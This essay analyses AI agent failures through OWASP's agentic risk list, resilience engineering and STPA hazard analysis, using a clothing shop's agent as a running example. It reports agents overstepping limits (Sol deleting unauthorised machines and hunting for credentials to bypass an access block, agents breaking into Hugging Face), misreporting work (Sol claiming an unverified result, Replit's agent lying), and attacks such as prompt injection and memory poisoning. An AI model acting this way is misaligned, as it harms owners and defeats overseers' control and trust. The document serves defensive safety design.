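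OWASP's separate list for agents focuses even more on attackers. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as a response to real incidents. The table compares the short definitions in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* with the examples Sotiropoulos (2026) used to explain the same risks in the slide set *Agentic Security*.

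| Risk | Definition, shortened from Microsoft | What starts the trouble in Sotiropoulos's example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent | An attacker's email |
| Tool misuse | Unsafe combinations of tools, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool output | An attacker's crafted input |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits inherited credentials or delegated trust | An attacker's request to an agent with a leaked token |
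| Supply chain | Outside tools or agents arrive compromised | An attacker's false tool data |
| Unexpected code execution | Code that an agent writes or starts does something unintended | An attacker's web page |
| Memory poisoning | Corrupted memory biases later actions | An attacker's planted text |
| Insecure messages between agents | Someone fakes, intercepts or alters messages | An attacker's fake agent |
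| Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and tools | A false alarm, either invented by an agent or planted |
| Exploited human trust | Someone abuses users' trust to get unsafe approvals | A poisoned memory entry |
| Rogue agents | An agent drifts or someone compromises it | Replit's agent, with no attacker |

Three of the definitions, those of tool misuse, cascading failures and rogue agents, clearly allow for an honest mistake, and the definition of unexpected code execution arguably does too. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a company's explanation of the tool misuse entry, gives the example of an agent deleting valuable data within its authorised privileges. Only two of the ten examples can happen without an attacker. In the cascading example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, other agents believe it, and together they shut down healthy systems. As in the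 CrowdStrike failure, the defence itself causes the outage.

Sotiropoulos describes rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats" and gives the example of Replit's agent, presenting it as one that deleted a database and then lied about it. This is an odd category for the example, because the agent had full permission to write to the production database. The obvious fix would be to remove that permission if the example were listed under excessive agency or tool misuse, but listing it under "rogue agents" makes a reader more likely to worry about the agent's character.

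Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from a company that sells security tools for programmers, also combines harm without an attacker and harm from an attack. It cites Knight Capital as a forerunner and stresses that no outsider attacked it. The lesson's main scenario, however, begins with a poisoned document. An indexing agent gradually hides security warnings from search results, and the investigators find no violation because the agent stays authenticated, logged and within its permissions.

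Cyera is therefore about half right. OWASP's definitions cover some honest mistakes, and many of its remedies would work on them, including the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving agents the minimum autonomy for safe, bounded tasks. But most of its examples involve an attacker, and people tend to build tests from examples. A team that turned Sotiropoulos's ten examples into tests would get a set similar to InjecAgent.

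### When the agent itself goes past a limit

In the cases so far, the agent did what it was asked but got it wrong. Sometimes an agent exceeds its authority without any outside interference, and then the distinction between mistakes and attacks is less useful.

OpenAI describes two such cases from its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that share real hardware), which OpenAI calls 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

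In the other case, a job on a remote computer couldn't read its files in the cloud. Sol searched hidden stores of credentials on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two other files to the remote computer, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the work running, but had not authorised it to look for credentials or move them between machines.

OpenAI does not rate either case on its monitoring system's 0-to-4 scale, but both resemble level 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not observed any in Sol. The top rating therefore depends on the agent's apparent purpose, not the size of the loss, so an agent that destroyed a company's only database through overeagerness would presumably get a 3.

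Overeagerness is also OpenAI's main explanation. It says its coding agents tend to read instructions too permissively and assume they may do anything nobody has clearly forbidden. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible.

Protecting the virtual machines requires nothing new from cyber defence. A credential that could delete only machines 1, 2 and 3 would have protected the others, whether Sol guessed carelessly or knew it was overstepping. The cloud files are harder to protect. The limit on the job's own credential had already kept Sol out of them, but Sol then looked for another credential and found one that opened them.

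The errors of an agent that does this are no longer random. Suppose there are ten ways round a limit, such as a forgotten password file or an old account, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being open. A mistake that hits one of them at random gets through 5 per cent of the time. An agent that tries all ten gets through about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). It can do this without intending harm, because it only has to keep looking when something blocks it. The same persistence made the supplier dangerous to the two price checks.

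Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that agents OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The intruders at Hugging Face were therefore another company's overreaching agents.

For agents that search like this, the security engineer's suspicious assumptions are right again. A powerful credential has to be kept out of the agent's reach even if the agent doesn't need it, because a persistent agent may find it. The log has to be kept where the agent can't alter it, and the agent's own report of its work can't replace the log. OpenAI describes a third case, in which Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

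The clean-up also depends on what went wrong. After an honest mistake, the shop can restore its records and correct the rule. But Sol copied the access tokens to a second computer, where an intruder might later find them. Although nobody stole the tokens, the safe response is to cancel them and issue new ones, as the shop would do with stolen passwords.

Sol stopped deleting when the user objected, which few intruders would do. But the user had to be watching to object, and by then Sol had already shut down the programs and removed the code.

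## What does resilience engineering say about failure without an attacker?

Resilience engineering studies how complex systems keep working, adapt and recover when conditions depart from plan, and how to design systems that do this. It grew out of research into accidents at power stations, in hospitals, at sea and in the air, few of which involved an adversary. Its researchers look for the causes of accidents in ordinary work, where people under pressure make reasonable choices that usually turn out well. Most of the main texts predate AI agents by many years, and not all of their ideas apply equally well to agents.

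### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argues that two properties together make a system prone to accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain both in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity means that parts of the system can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't understand in time. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly changes the others. "Normal" means inherent in the system rather than frequent. An Ohio University *Book Review* quotes Perrow's comparison with death, which is normal even though each person dies only once.

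The misnamed notes file silenced Wu's assistant for 13 hours. This failure was interactively complex, so checking the components one at a time would have found nothing wrong. PocketOS's backups were tightly coupled to its data, so one request removed both before anyone could step in.

Perrow concluded that precautions can cause accidents of their own because they add complexity, and that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Adding agents can have a similar effect. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which some hierarchies of agents broke authorisation rules more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when they finished more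 of their tasks.

Dulac and colleagues reply that Perrow considered only one kind of precaution, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with strictly limited handovers, and it keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Railway loosened coupling when it made its API wait 48 hours before deleting anything, which added plenty of slack with very little complexity. Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, are therefore useful even to a designer who rejects his pessimism, because the designer can work to reduce them.

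### Drift towards the boundary

A workplace with good safeguards can become dangerous without anyone deciding that it should. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Rasmussen (1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. Managers push away from bankruptcy and staff push away from overwork, and both move the work towards the unsafe boundary. Small daily variations in how people work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of gas molecules, give them many chances to discover a cheaper or easier method.

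Extra safeguards can hide this drift. If a job has three safeguards and somebody skips one, nothing visible happens, so the safeguards tend to decay together. Rasmussen analyses the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and the crew's working patterns. Each was trying to work cost-effectively, and none could see how the decisions combined.

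An agent's permissions can drift in the same way. Suppose the clothing shop at first lets its agent only label duplicate customer records, and an employee deletes them. This takes an hour a day, so the manager lets the agent delete them. The agent keeps stopping for approval, so the manager turns approval off. Then the agent's credential fails on an old table, and somebody gives it the staff password. Each change saves time, and nothing bad happens until the agent gets a rule wrong. This example is invented, but PocketOS's token and Matt Shumer's full-access mode show the kind of broad access that such a sequence can produce, though they may have come about differently.

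Rasmussen doubts two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People adapt to a wider margin and use it up, and a campaign works only while the company keeps it going. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. Before each run, the shop's software could show the manager how many records the agent could delete with its present permissions. If the figure was 400 in spring and is 40,000 in autumn, the manager can see the drift before it causes harm.

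### Why the last command explains so little

In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the American doctor Cook makes 18 short points about accidents, mainly with hospitals in mind. Software engineers later adopted the text. A 2009 Kitchen Soap blog post of the same name, about running web services, calls it required reading.

According to Cook, complex systems always contain several flaws but keep running because they have redundant parts and people work around the problems. A disaster happens only when several small failures combine, each of them necessary but not enough on its own. He concludes that naming a single "root cause" is wrong and satisfies a social need to blame somebody. The PocketOS incident fits this account well, because the agent's command did so much damage only in combination with the broad token, the instant deletion and the shared backups.

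Two of Cook's points fit agents less well. The first is his assumption that a dangerous system has many layers of defence, as a hospital does. On Shumer's Mac, with full access on, one wrong path was enough to cause harm. The second is his rule that catastrophe requires multiple failures. Shumer's case fits the rule if turning on full access counts as a failure, but if every absent safeguard counts as one, the rule can never be wrong.

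Cook also says that fixing the last step of an accident does little good, because the exact combination of flaws rarely recurs. That may be true in a hospital, but thousands of people run the same agent on the same model, so the same accident can happen to several of them in a week, as it did with the home directories in July 2026. A narrow repair to shared software is therefore more useful than Cook's argument suggests, provided it addresses the actual fault. The longer list of dangerous commands in Codex probably did not.

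### Four abilities and a trade-off

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel helped found resilience engineering. *Epilogue*, a chapter on measuring resilience, defines it as a system's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep up required operations. The chapter names four abilities that together make this possible: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. In a set of slides, Hollnagel (2010) adds that a system lacking any one of them is not resilient, even if it excels at some of the others.

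The shop's stopping rule, which suspends its agent after it has deleted one per cent of all customers, illustrates the four abilities. Responding requires somebody who knows what to do when the agent stops on a Sunday. Monitoring means watching the number of deletions before it reaches the limit. Anticipating means asking in October what the Christmas rush will do to the customer list. Learning means checking, after the surname mistake, whether the mailing program uses the same rule. Knight Capital did badly on all four. It had no procedure for halting its router, for example, and it drew only a narrow lesson from its 2011 loss.

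Hollnagel's other well-known idea, from his 2009 book *The ETTO Principle*, is the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off between resources used to prepare an activity and resources used to do it. In a passage that mamund (2014) copied into reading notes, Hollnagel says nobody can maximise efficiency and thoroughness at once, and no activity can succeed without a minimum of each. A nurse who checked everything twice would not have time to see every patient on the ward. People routinely skip checks, usually without harm, and an investigator notices a skipped check only when something goes wrong.

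An agent makes this trade-off most clearly when it decides whether to check before running a destructive command. Reading Railway's documentation would have taken the PocketOS agent a few seconds and cost a little money. Guessing is faster and often works. Hollnagel would not have described an agent this way, because he thought machines could make the trade-off only if somebody designed or programmed it into them. The trade-off is then "algorithmic rather than heuristic", as mamund's notes also record. Language models don't fit neatly into either category, because no programmer writes down when the model should check, but training and instructions make checking more or less likely. OpenAI changed that likelihood when it dropped the extra instructions to be cautious for GPT-5.6. The developer has therefore made part of the trade-off before the shop's task begins, and the shop may not know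 how strongly the model favours speed over checking.

### Four things called resilience

In *Four concepts for resilience*, the American engineer Woods (2015) sorted the many uses of the word "resilience" into four groups. The examples in the table are from the shop's clean-up of its customer list.

| Meaning | What it involves | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Recovering from harm and returning to normal | Staff restore wrongly deleted customers from a copy |
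| Robustness | Absorbing a wider range of disturbances | The database refuses to delete anyone who bought something that week |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching when a surprise exceeds what the system can normally handle | Staff slow the agent, postpone other work and bring in a second checker |
| Sustained adaptability | Keeping the ability to adapt as conditions change over years | The shop can still cope after it has changed its model, database and staff |

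Making a system more resilient in one sense can make it less resilient in another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and are harder to replace after a storm.

The most important distinction for an agent's owner is between robustness and graceful extensibility. A robust workflow withstands disturbances that its designers foresaw. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness, a rapid collapse when events push a system past the limits of what it can handle. Making a system more robust can leave it just as brittle outside those limits, or more so. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) cites earlier work showing that as systems grow and become more interdependent,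 their average performance improves but a larger share of their failures are big ones.

Railway's recovery of the PocketOS data is a small example of graceful extensibility, because staff used copies meant for a data-centre failure to undo an agent's deletion. But Crane's long wait for an answer showed that this kind of recovery wasn't a dependable service.

### Preparing for a surprise

Nobody can write a specific rule for an unforeseen event, so Woods argues that the capacity to adapt must exist before the surprise arrives. An agent workflow therefore needs at least spare capacity, an early warning when that capacity is running out, and a way for a person to take over.

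Suppose an employee at the shop can check 40 doubtful pairs of customers an hour, and the agent normally sends 30. The shop then buys a rival's customer list, and the agent starts sending 60. The backlog grows by 20 pairs an hour and reaches 160, or four hours' work, by the end of an eight-hour day. The agent has not yet deleted anyone wrongly, so a screen that counts errors would show nothing unusual.

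Woods calls the underlying problem saturation. A system is saturated when it has used all its capacity responding to current events and has none left for the next. In the example, the employee is saturated within the first hour, as the growing backlog shows. If the manager tells the employee to clear the backlog by approving pairs in bulk, the response is brittle because the pairs are no longer properly checked. If the agent instead slows down whenever more than 40 pairs are waiting, the shop keeps its check and loses only speed. With a second employee who knows the job, the shop could keep both the check and the speed.

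The second employee also needs to be able to take over from the agent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, list what a supervisor needs: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. The list came from a three-day workshop with 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026, so it is informed opinion rather than a test result. In the shop, the employee would need to be able to stop the agent, see which pairs it has merged and which it has half finished, and restore a customer's record without first ringing the manager.

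Pan and colleagues argue that when an AI system notices its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, an evaluation should count this as a success. Many tests instead score it as an unfinished task.

Woods thinks organisations adapt because people near the work take initiative, and that strict pressure to follow the plan destroys it. This is in tension with the previous section's examples of overreaching agents, since GPT-5.6 Sol was taking initiative when it searched for another credential to get round an access problem. Woods does warn that undirected initiative can leave people working at cross-purposes, and he describes catching and resolving surprises as a "fundamentally human capability". A sensible compromise might be to let an agent improvise only to do less, by slowing down, stopping or asking, and to have a person decide on any improvisation that would widen its access.

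### Can anyone test these ideas?

These theories are easier to illustrate than to test, partly because their central quantities are hard to measure. *Epilogue* says resilience can't be measured by counting accidents, because resilience is something a system does and accidents are outcomes. That is reasonable for rare events, but it rules out the most obvious test. The chapter proposes rating an organisation on the four abilities instead. A later chapter, *Using the Resilience Assessment Grid to Analyse and Improve Organisational Resilience*, adapts that method for a hospital ward and says practitioners still lack practical tools. An owner of AI agents would want to know whether highly rated organisations go on to lose less, which a rating alone can't establish.

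Perrow's theory has the same problem. Researchers of "high reliability organisations" pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, which would be evidence against his theory. Dulac and colleagues answer that both are loosely coupled, so their safety supports it. If experts can classify the same system as either tightly or loosely coupled after seeing its safety record, that record does little to test the theory.

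Hindsight is another problem. Cook warns that knowing the outcome distorts every judgement about what people should have noticed, and Woods and Hollnagel, in *Prologue*, complain that hindsight has dominated safety research. Yet Rasmussen bases his account of drift largely on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. An investigator who looks for neglected safeguards after a disaster will usually find some. There are no court reports on ferry companies that neglected just as many safeguards but never lost a ship, so the reports can't show how much drift raises the risk.

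The other evidence varies in strength. Woods relies on field studies of how people handled trouble in space shuttle mission control, emergency departments and web companies, and on a historical comparison of armies that did and didn't adapt to surprises. These studies are good evidence that people routinely fill gaps that a plan leaves open. They are much weaker evidence of how many accidents this prevents, because researchers seldom see what would have happened otherwise. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which pressure to improve performance pushes an organisation towards catastrophic failure. Because the simulation is built from Rasmussen's description, it shows that his account is internally consistent, but not that real companies behave that way.

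Agent workflows could provide better evidence than ferries did, because software can record every permission change, every skipped approval and the length of every queue before anyone knows whether an accident will follow. A company with hundreds of similar workflows could check whether those that drifted furthest later had the largest losses. Testers could also overload two copies of the shop's workflow in staging, one with a spare checker and one without, and compare how many customers each wrongly deletes.

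Critics also say that the field offers few design rules. The advice to "be ready to adapt" doesn't help the shop decide how many employees to hire. Woods's measure of saturation is the most useful exception, because a manager can compare the remaining capacity with the likely demand. But in 2018 he wrote that the field still had to specify which arrangement of a system gives people the right amount of initiative. IRGC (2018), a Swiss-based centre for the study of risk, adds that resilience may fail to discourage people from taking inappropriate risks. For example, a manager who knows the shop can restore any record in five minutes may well give its agent the staff password.

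### Leveson against Safety-II

The sharpest criticism comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who edited a founding book of the field with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006. She criticises the distinction Hollnagel drew in 2014 between Safety-I and Safety-II. He defined Safety-I as having as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II as having as many things as possible go right. Safety-I investigators study failures and treat people mainly as a hazard, while Safety-II investigators study everyday work and treat people as a source of flexibility. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020), another critique, treats Safety-II as one of several names for resilience engineering.

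In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Safety-I a straw man. She writes that in 40 years of work on aircraft, weapons and chemical plants, she never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything. Engineers have long tried to prevent accidents before they happen, she argues, so Hollnagel is wrong to describe their approach as merely reactive. She considers Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it relies on operators to make up for poor design, and industries that did so in the past tended to blame the operators when people died.

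In a later paper on healthcare, *Safety-III*, Leveson adds that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while it pollutes the river, so more things can go right even as more go wrong. The false "Hugging Face crisis" digest in Wu's system is a similar case, since it arrived on time and read well. She also warns against learning from success, because a long run without accidents makes people confident while the risk stays the same. The arithmetic of rare errors supports this warning, since even hundreds of clean runs don't rule out a rare error that empties the customer list.

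Hollnagel's defenders have two main replies. The first is that he never proposed abandoning the older methods. According to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, he credits Safety-I with large reductions in risk and does not claim that it holds progress back. Leveson finds this exasperating. She says he spends 200 pages attacking successful practices and then recommends that everyone keep using them.

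The other reply is more substantial. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Safe by design* (2020) sets out the two positions. Leveson holds that a system that depends on people improvising is dangerous because its designers have not finished their job. Resilience engineers answer that no design is ever complete, so people will have to improvise. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, draws a similar contrast between centralised control and "guided adaptability".

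For agents, Leveson seems right about dangers that people can already name. A credential that can't delete volumes is cheaper and more dependable than an alert employee, and the shop shouldn't wait to learn from daily practice that its agent might delete the wrong customers. She also agrees with Cook that accidents have no single root cause, and she wants resilience too, as long as engineers build it into the whole system. The next section covers her method for finding hazards in advance. But her opponents are right that some trouble will be new. When Google's password manager failed in 2012, the design provided no further solution, and an employee opened the safe with a power drill.

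Her straw man charge is also weaker for AI than for aviation, because the public record of agent incidents consists almost entirely of things that went wrong, as the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues showed. Studying cases where a limit or an alert person stopped an agent in time would fill a gap, whatever one thinks of Safety-II. Neither side is likely to concede the wider argument soon. In *Debates and politics in safety science*, Haavik (2021) found that the core arguments in this and two related disputes had been "remarkably stable over the years".

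### What AI researchers mean by resilience

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working when one of its parts fails, usually in a way the designers expected. A program that retries a failed call, or switches to a second model when the first is unavailable, is fault tolerant. AI researchers sometimes use "resilience" to mean little more than this.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, takes its terms directly from Woods. The researchers argue that earlier work on such agents confuses resilience with security against attackers or with stability under fixed disturbances. They tested ten agent systems on 400 household tasks in a simulated home, introduced disturbances and measured the extra work each agent needed to recover. In successful runs, physical disturbances raised this "recovery cost" from 11.6 to 36.3 on the researchers'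 scale. Two of the systems, Reflexion and CoPAL, would look almost equal in a test that recorded only success (56.3 and 55.8 per cent), but one needed 4.8 times as much recovery work as the other.

Recovery cost is a fair measure of rebound, but the paper's measure of graceful extensibility is more doubtful. The researchers increase a disturbance on a scale from 0 to 1 and find the highest level at which an agent still meets standards for progress, recovery cost, stability and safety. This measures how much of a known disturbance the agent can tolerate, which Woods would call robustness. To test graceful extensibility in his sense, they would need to push the agent past that level with something unexpected and see whether it could draw on new resources, such as another robot or a person. The researchers leave out sustained adaptability because it is harder to observe within individual tasks.

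Other researchers work on the same problems under different names. Pan and colleagues call their approach reliability engineering. They want AI failures to be detectable, limited in severity and recoverable, which covers rebound and robustness. Jenkins and colleagues, writing about security, warn that one misconfigured agent can set off failures in others that depend on it, and that such systems may have more interacting parts than a human analyst can reason about. Perrow described a nuclear plant in very similar terms.

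Word choice matters when somebody decides what to buy or build. The shop's supplier might call its agent resilient because it retries every failed call. Those retries give the shop some protection against a brief network fault, but they make an overload worse.

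## How can a missing limit be found before the workflow runs?

Leveson's method is a form of hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, done before the system runs. It starts from an unusual account of what an accident is, and an analyst can turn its results into testable limits.

### Accidents with nothing broken

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars could not drive off ferries on the coast of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted the cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they did on the ferries. No part of any car had failed, but the ferries stood idle until enough tow trucks arrived.

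Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers cases like this by treating accidents as failures of control. A controller is a person, team or program that directs something else. It sends control actions, such as "delete this" or "stop", and gets feedback about the result. It chooses these actions using a process model, its picture of the state of whatever it controls. An accident happens when this control fails to keep the system within its safety constraints. A broken part can cause this, but so can a wrong process model or a late control action.

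Thomas (2024) attributes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to false feedback. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a touchdown signal in mid-air. The software's process model then wrongly indicated that the lander was on the ground, so the software switched off the engines 40 metres up. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers knew the legs could produce such signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements.

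### An agent that removes unused storage

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. It has four steps: name the losses, draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions, and find the scenarios that lead to those actions.

Suppose the clothing shop rents 60 storage volumes from a cloud company and thinks it no longer needs a third of them. It gives an agent the weekly task of deleting every volume that nobody has used for 30 days.

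The manager first names the losses. The shop could lose data it needs, its website could go down, or it could keep paying for storage it doesn't need. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the agent can delete the only copy of data the shop needs. This can be true for months without causing harm, which gives the shop time to notice it. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a constraint, which is that the agent must not be able to delete the only copy of needed data.

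The control structure for this workflow is small enough to write in two lines:

- **Control:** manager → task, stop → agent → list, copy, delete → storage service
- **Feedback:** storage service → last-used dates, confirmations → agent → weekly report → manager

Even this sketch shows a gap, because the manager hears about a deletion only after it has happened.

In the third step, the analyst checks each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. The table lists these for the agent's requests to the storage service, with a limit and a test for each.

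| Kind of unsafe action | In the shop | Limit | Test in staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent leaves old test volumes in place, and the shop keeps paying | The service itself removes each test volume on an end date | Switch off the agent and check that a test volume still disappears on time |
| Given when harmful | The agent deletes the Christmas catalogue photos, which nobody opens from January to October | The agent's credential can delete only volumes that staff have labelled disposable | Use the credential on an unlabelled volume and check that the service refuses |
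| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent lists idle volumes on Monday and deletes them on Friday, after an employee has started using one | The service refuses to delete a volume that anyone has used since the agent listed it | Open a file on a listed volume, then request its deletion |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops copying a volume halfway and deletes the original, or keeps deleting long after something has gone wrong | The service requires a copy that matches the original, and refuses a sixth deletion in any run | Interrupt a copy and request the deletion; separately, request six deletions |

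These are particular cases of the six limits on authority, quantity and so on. The storage service enforces all of them, but staff have to label volumes, and the agent will leave some real waste in place because nobody labelled it.

The Christmas photos play the same role in this example as the ferry cars. The service reports the dates correctly and the agent applies its rule correctly, but something unused for 30 days may still be needed.

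### How the unsafe action comes about

The fourth step can show that a limit from the third is weaker than it looks. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, sort the possible scenarios into four groups, and the storage workflow has examples of each:

- The controller behaves wrongly. The agent misreads a date and treats a busy volume as idle.
- The feedback is wrong or missing. The last-used date counts only visits from the website, so a volume that the accounts program reads every night looks idle.
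- The command never arrives. The manager presses stop, but the agent's software checks for messages only between runs.
- The controlled system behaves wrongly. The service deletes a volume's copies along with the volume, as happened to PocketOS's backups.

If the last-used date doesn't reflect use by the accounts program, the limit in the third row of the table will let the agent delete a volume that is in use. If deleting the original also deletes its copies, requiring a copy won't protect the data. The shop would have to fix both problems before relying on those limits.

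Google had a very similar failure in 2021, which Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe in an article published by USENIX, an association of computing professionals. Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources, and an automatic tool reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less. The tool received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota well below what the service was using. It delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody received notice of the pending change. The reduction took effect and caused a significant outage.

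Engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the tool calculated quotas, but less to how it learned what a service was using. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say they often find that feedback is less well understood than control. Their case also shows why a waiting period needs its own test. If the shop's storage service held every deletion for a week, someone should check that a notice reaches the manager in that time.

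Two advocates of STPA report that it has found hundreds of scenarios in Google's systems before they led to an outage. They don't say how many would have caused one, but Google has kept using the method, and its page on STAMP lists conference talks about STPA from 2025.

### What changes when somebody wants the harm

STPA-Sec, by Young and Leveson, extends STPA to security. The analyst still begins with losses, a control structure and unsafe actions, and adds deliberate acts only when looking for scenarios. Deleting the Christmas photos is harmful whoever causes it, but the scenarios now also include an adversary who steals the agent's credential or hides an instruction in a file that the agent reads.

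Some of the shop's limits then need changing:

| Limit | What an adversary could do | Change that makes it work for both |
|---|---|---|
| Test volumes disappear on an end date | Put an early end date on a live volume | Only staff can set end dates |
| Only labelled volumes can go | Label everything disposable | The agent's credential can't change labels |
| No deletion after recent use | Wait until the volume is idle | None; this limit is mainly for mistakes |
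| No deletion without a matching copy | Delete the copy as well | The agent's credential can't delete copies |
| Five deletions a run | Start one run after another | Five deletions a day, however many runs |

All four changes also help against mistakes. An agent might label a volume disposable to finish its task, and a software fault might start one run after another. The shop can therefore do one analysis for both purposes, provided the analyst asks both kinds of question in the last step.

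The list of losses may grow, however. A thief may want to read the customers' addresses rather than delete them, and every backup the shop makes is one more place to steal them from. The shop should still make backups, but it has to protect them as carefully as the originals.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for much longer. They list a system's components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects up through the system. They then usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability. In one common version, each score runs from 1 to 5, and the three are multiplied to give a priority between 1 and 125.

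For the storage workflow, FMEA would readily produce rows such as "the service is unavailable" or "a copy is corrupted". It would be less likely to include the loss of the Christmas photos, since no component fails. A 2018 slide from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, separates "unreliable but not unsafe" from "unsafe but not unreliable". An agent that reliably deletes everything idle, including the shop's photos, is unsafe, while one that crashes every week before deleting anything is unreliable but safe.

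The contrast is less sharp in practice, because software engineers have adapted FMEA to cover wrong behaviour as well as breakdowns. An experienced analyst could add a row for "agent deletes a needed volume".

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Two independent studies support only part of this claim.

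Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis on three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

| Method | Score for safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
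|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most but took the longest, and its lead over FMEA per hour of work is small. The researchers call the first score "recall", which normally means the share of everything there is to find. But the three scores add up to exactly 1, so each seems to be a method's share of the requirements the students wrote down. Nobody knows how many requirements the students missed. Each method's score also rests on only three group reports, by people with little experience of safety analysis.

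Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, had one analyst apply each method to the same automatic collision-braking system for cars. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 30 different hazards in all. Eight appeared only in the FMEA. The researchers count nine that appeared only in the STPA, but their table shows eleven, because two of the STPA hazards each match two from the FMEA. By either count, each method missed more than a quarter of the 30.

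The STPA analyst described causes in more detail, particularly delayed or missing signals, and found some hazards that the FMEA missed in how components interact. The FMEA analyst could rank the hazards, while STPA has no step for ranking. Because only one person applied each method, some of the difference may come from the people. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, which seems right for the shop. It could use STPA to find the problem with the Christmas photos and a short FMEA to decide what to do when the storage service is down.

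### What STPA has found in AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published scenario in which an AI company does its own research with an agent that may not be trustworthy. Many of the causes Mylius found are not technical, although most of the scenario's safeguards are. In one example, staff detect a problem but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants the work finished, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the software sends the agent a reset command, the reset doesn't fully work, and nothing checks whether it did. The shop could have the first problem if its manager left the storage agent running during a sale, and the second if the manager assumed that pressing stop had stopped it.

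Mylius started with 18 hazards but worked through only one of them and four of the unsafe actions. He took the hazards from an existing threat model, so any hazard missing from that model would also be missing from his analysis. He didn't study a real company's system, and he grants that another systematic method might have found the same causes. His paper is good evidence that STPA leads an analyst to look at people and feedback as well as software, but it can't show how much STPA would miss.

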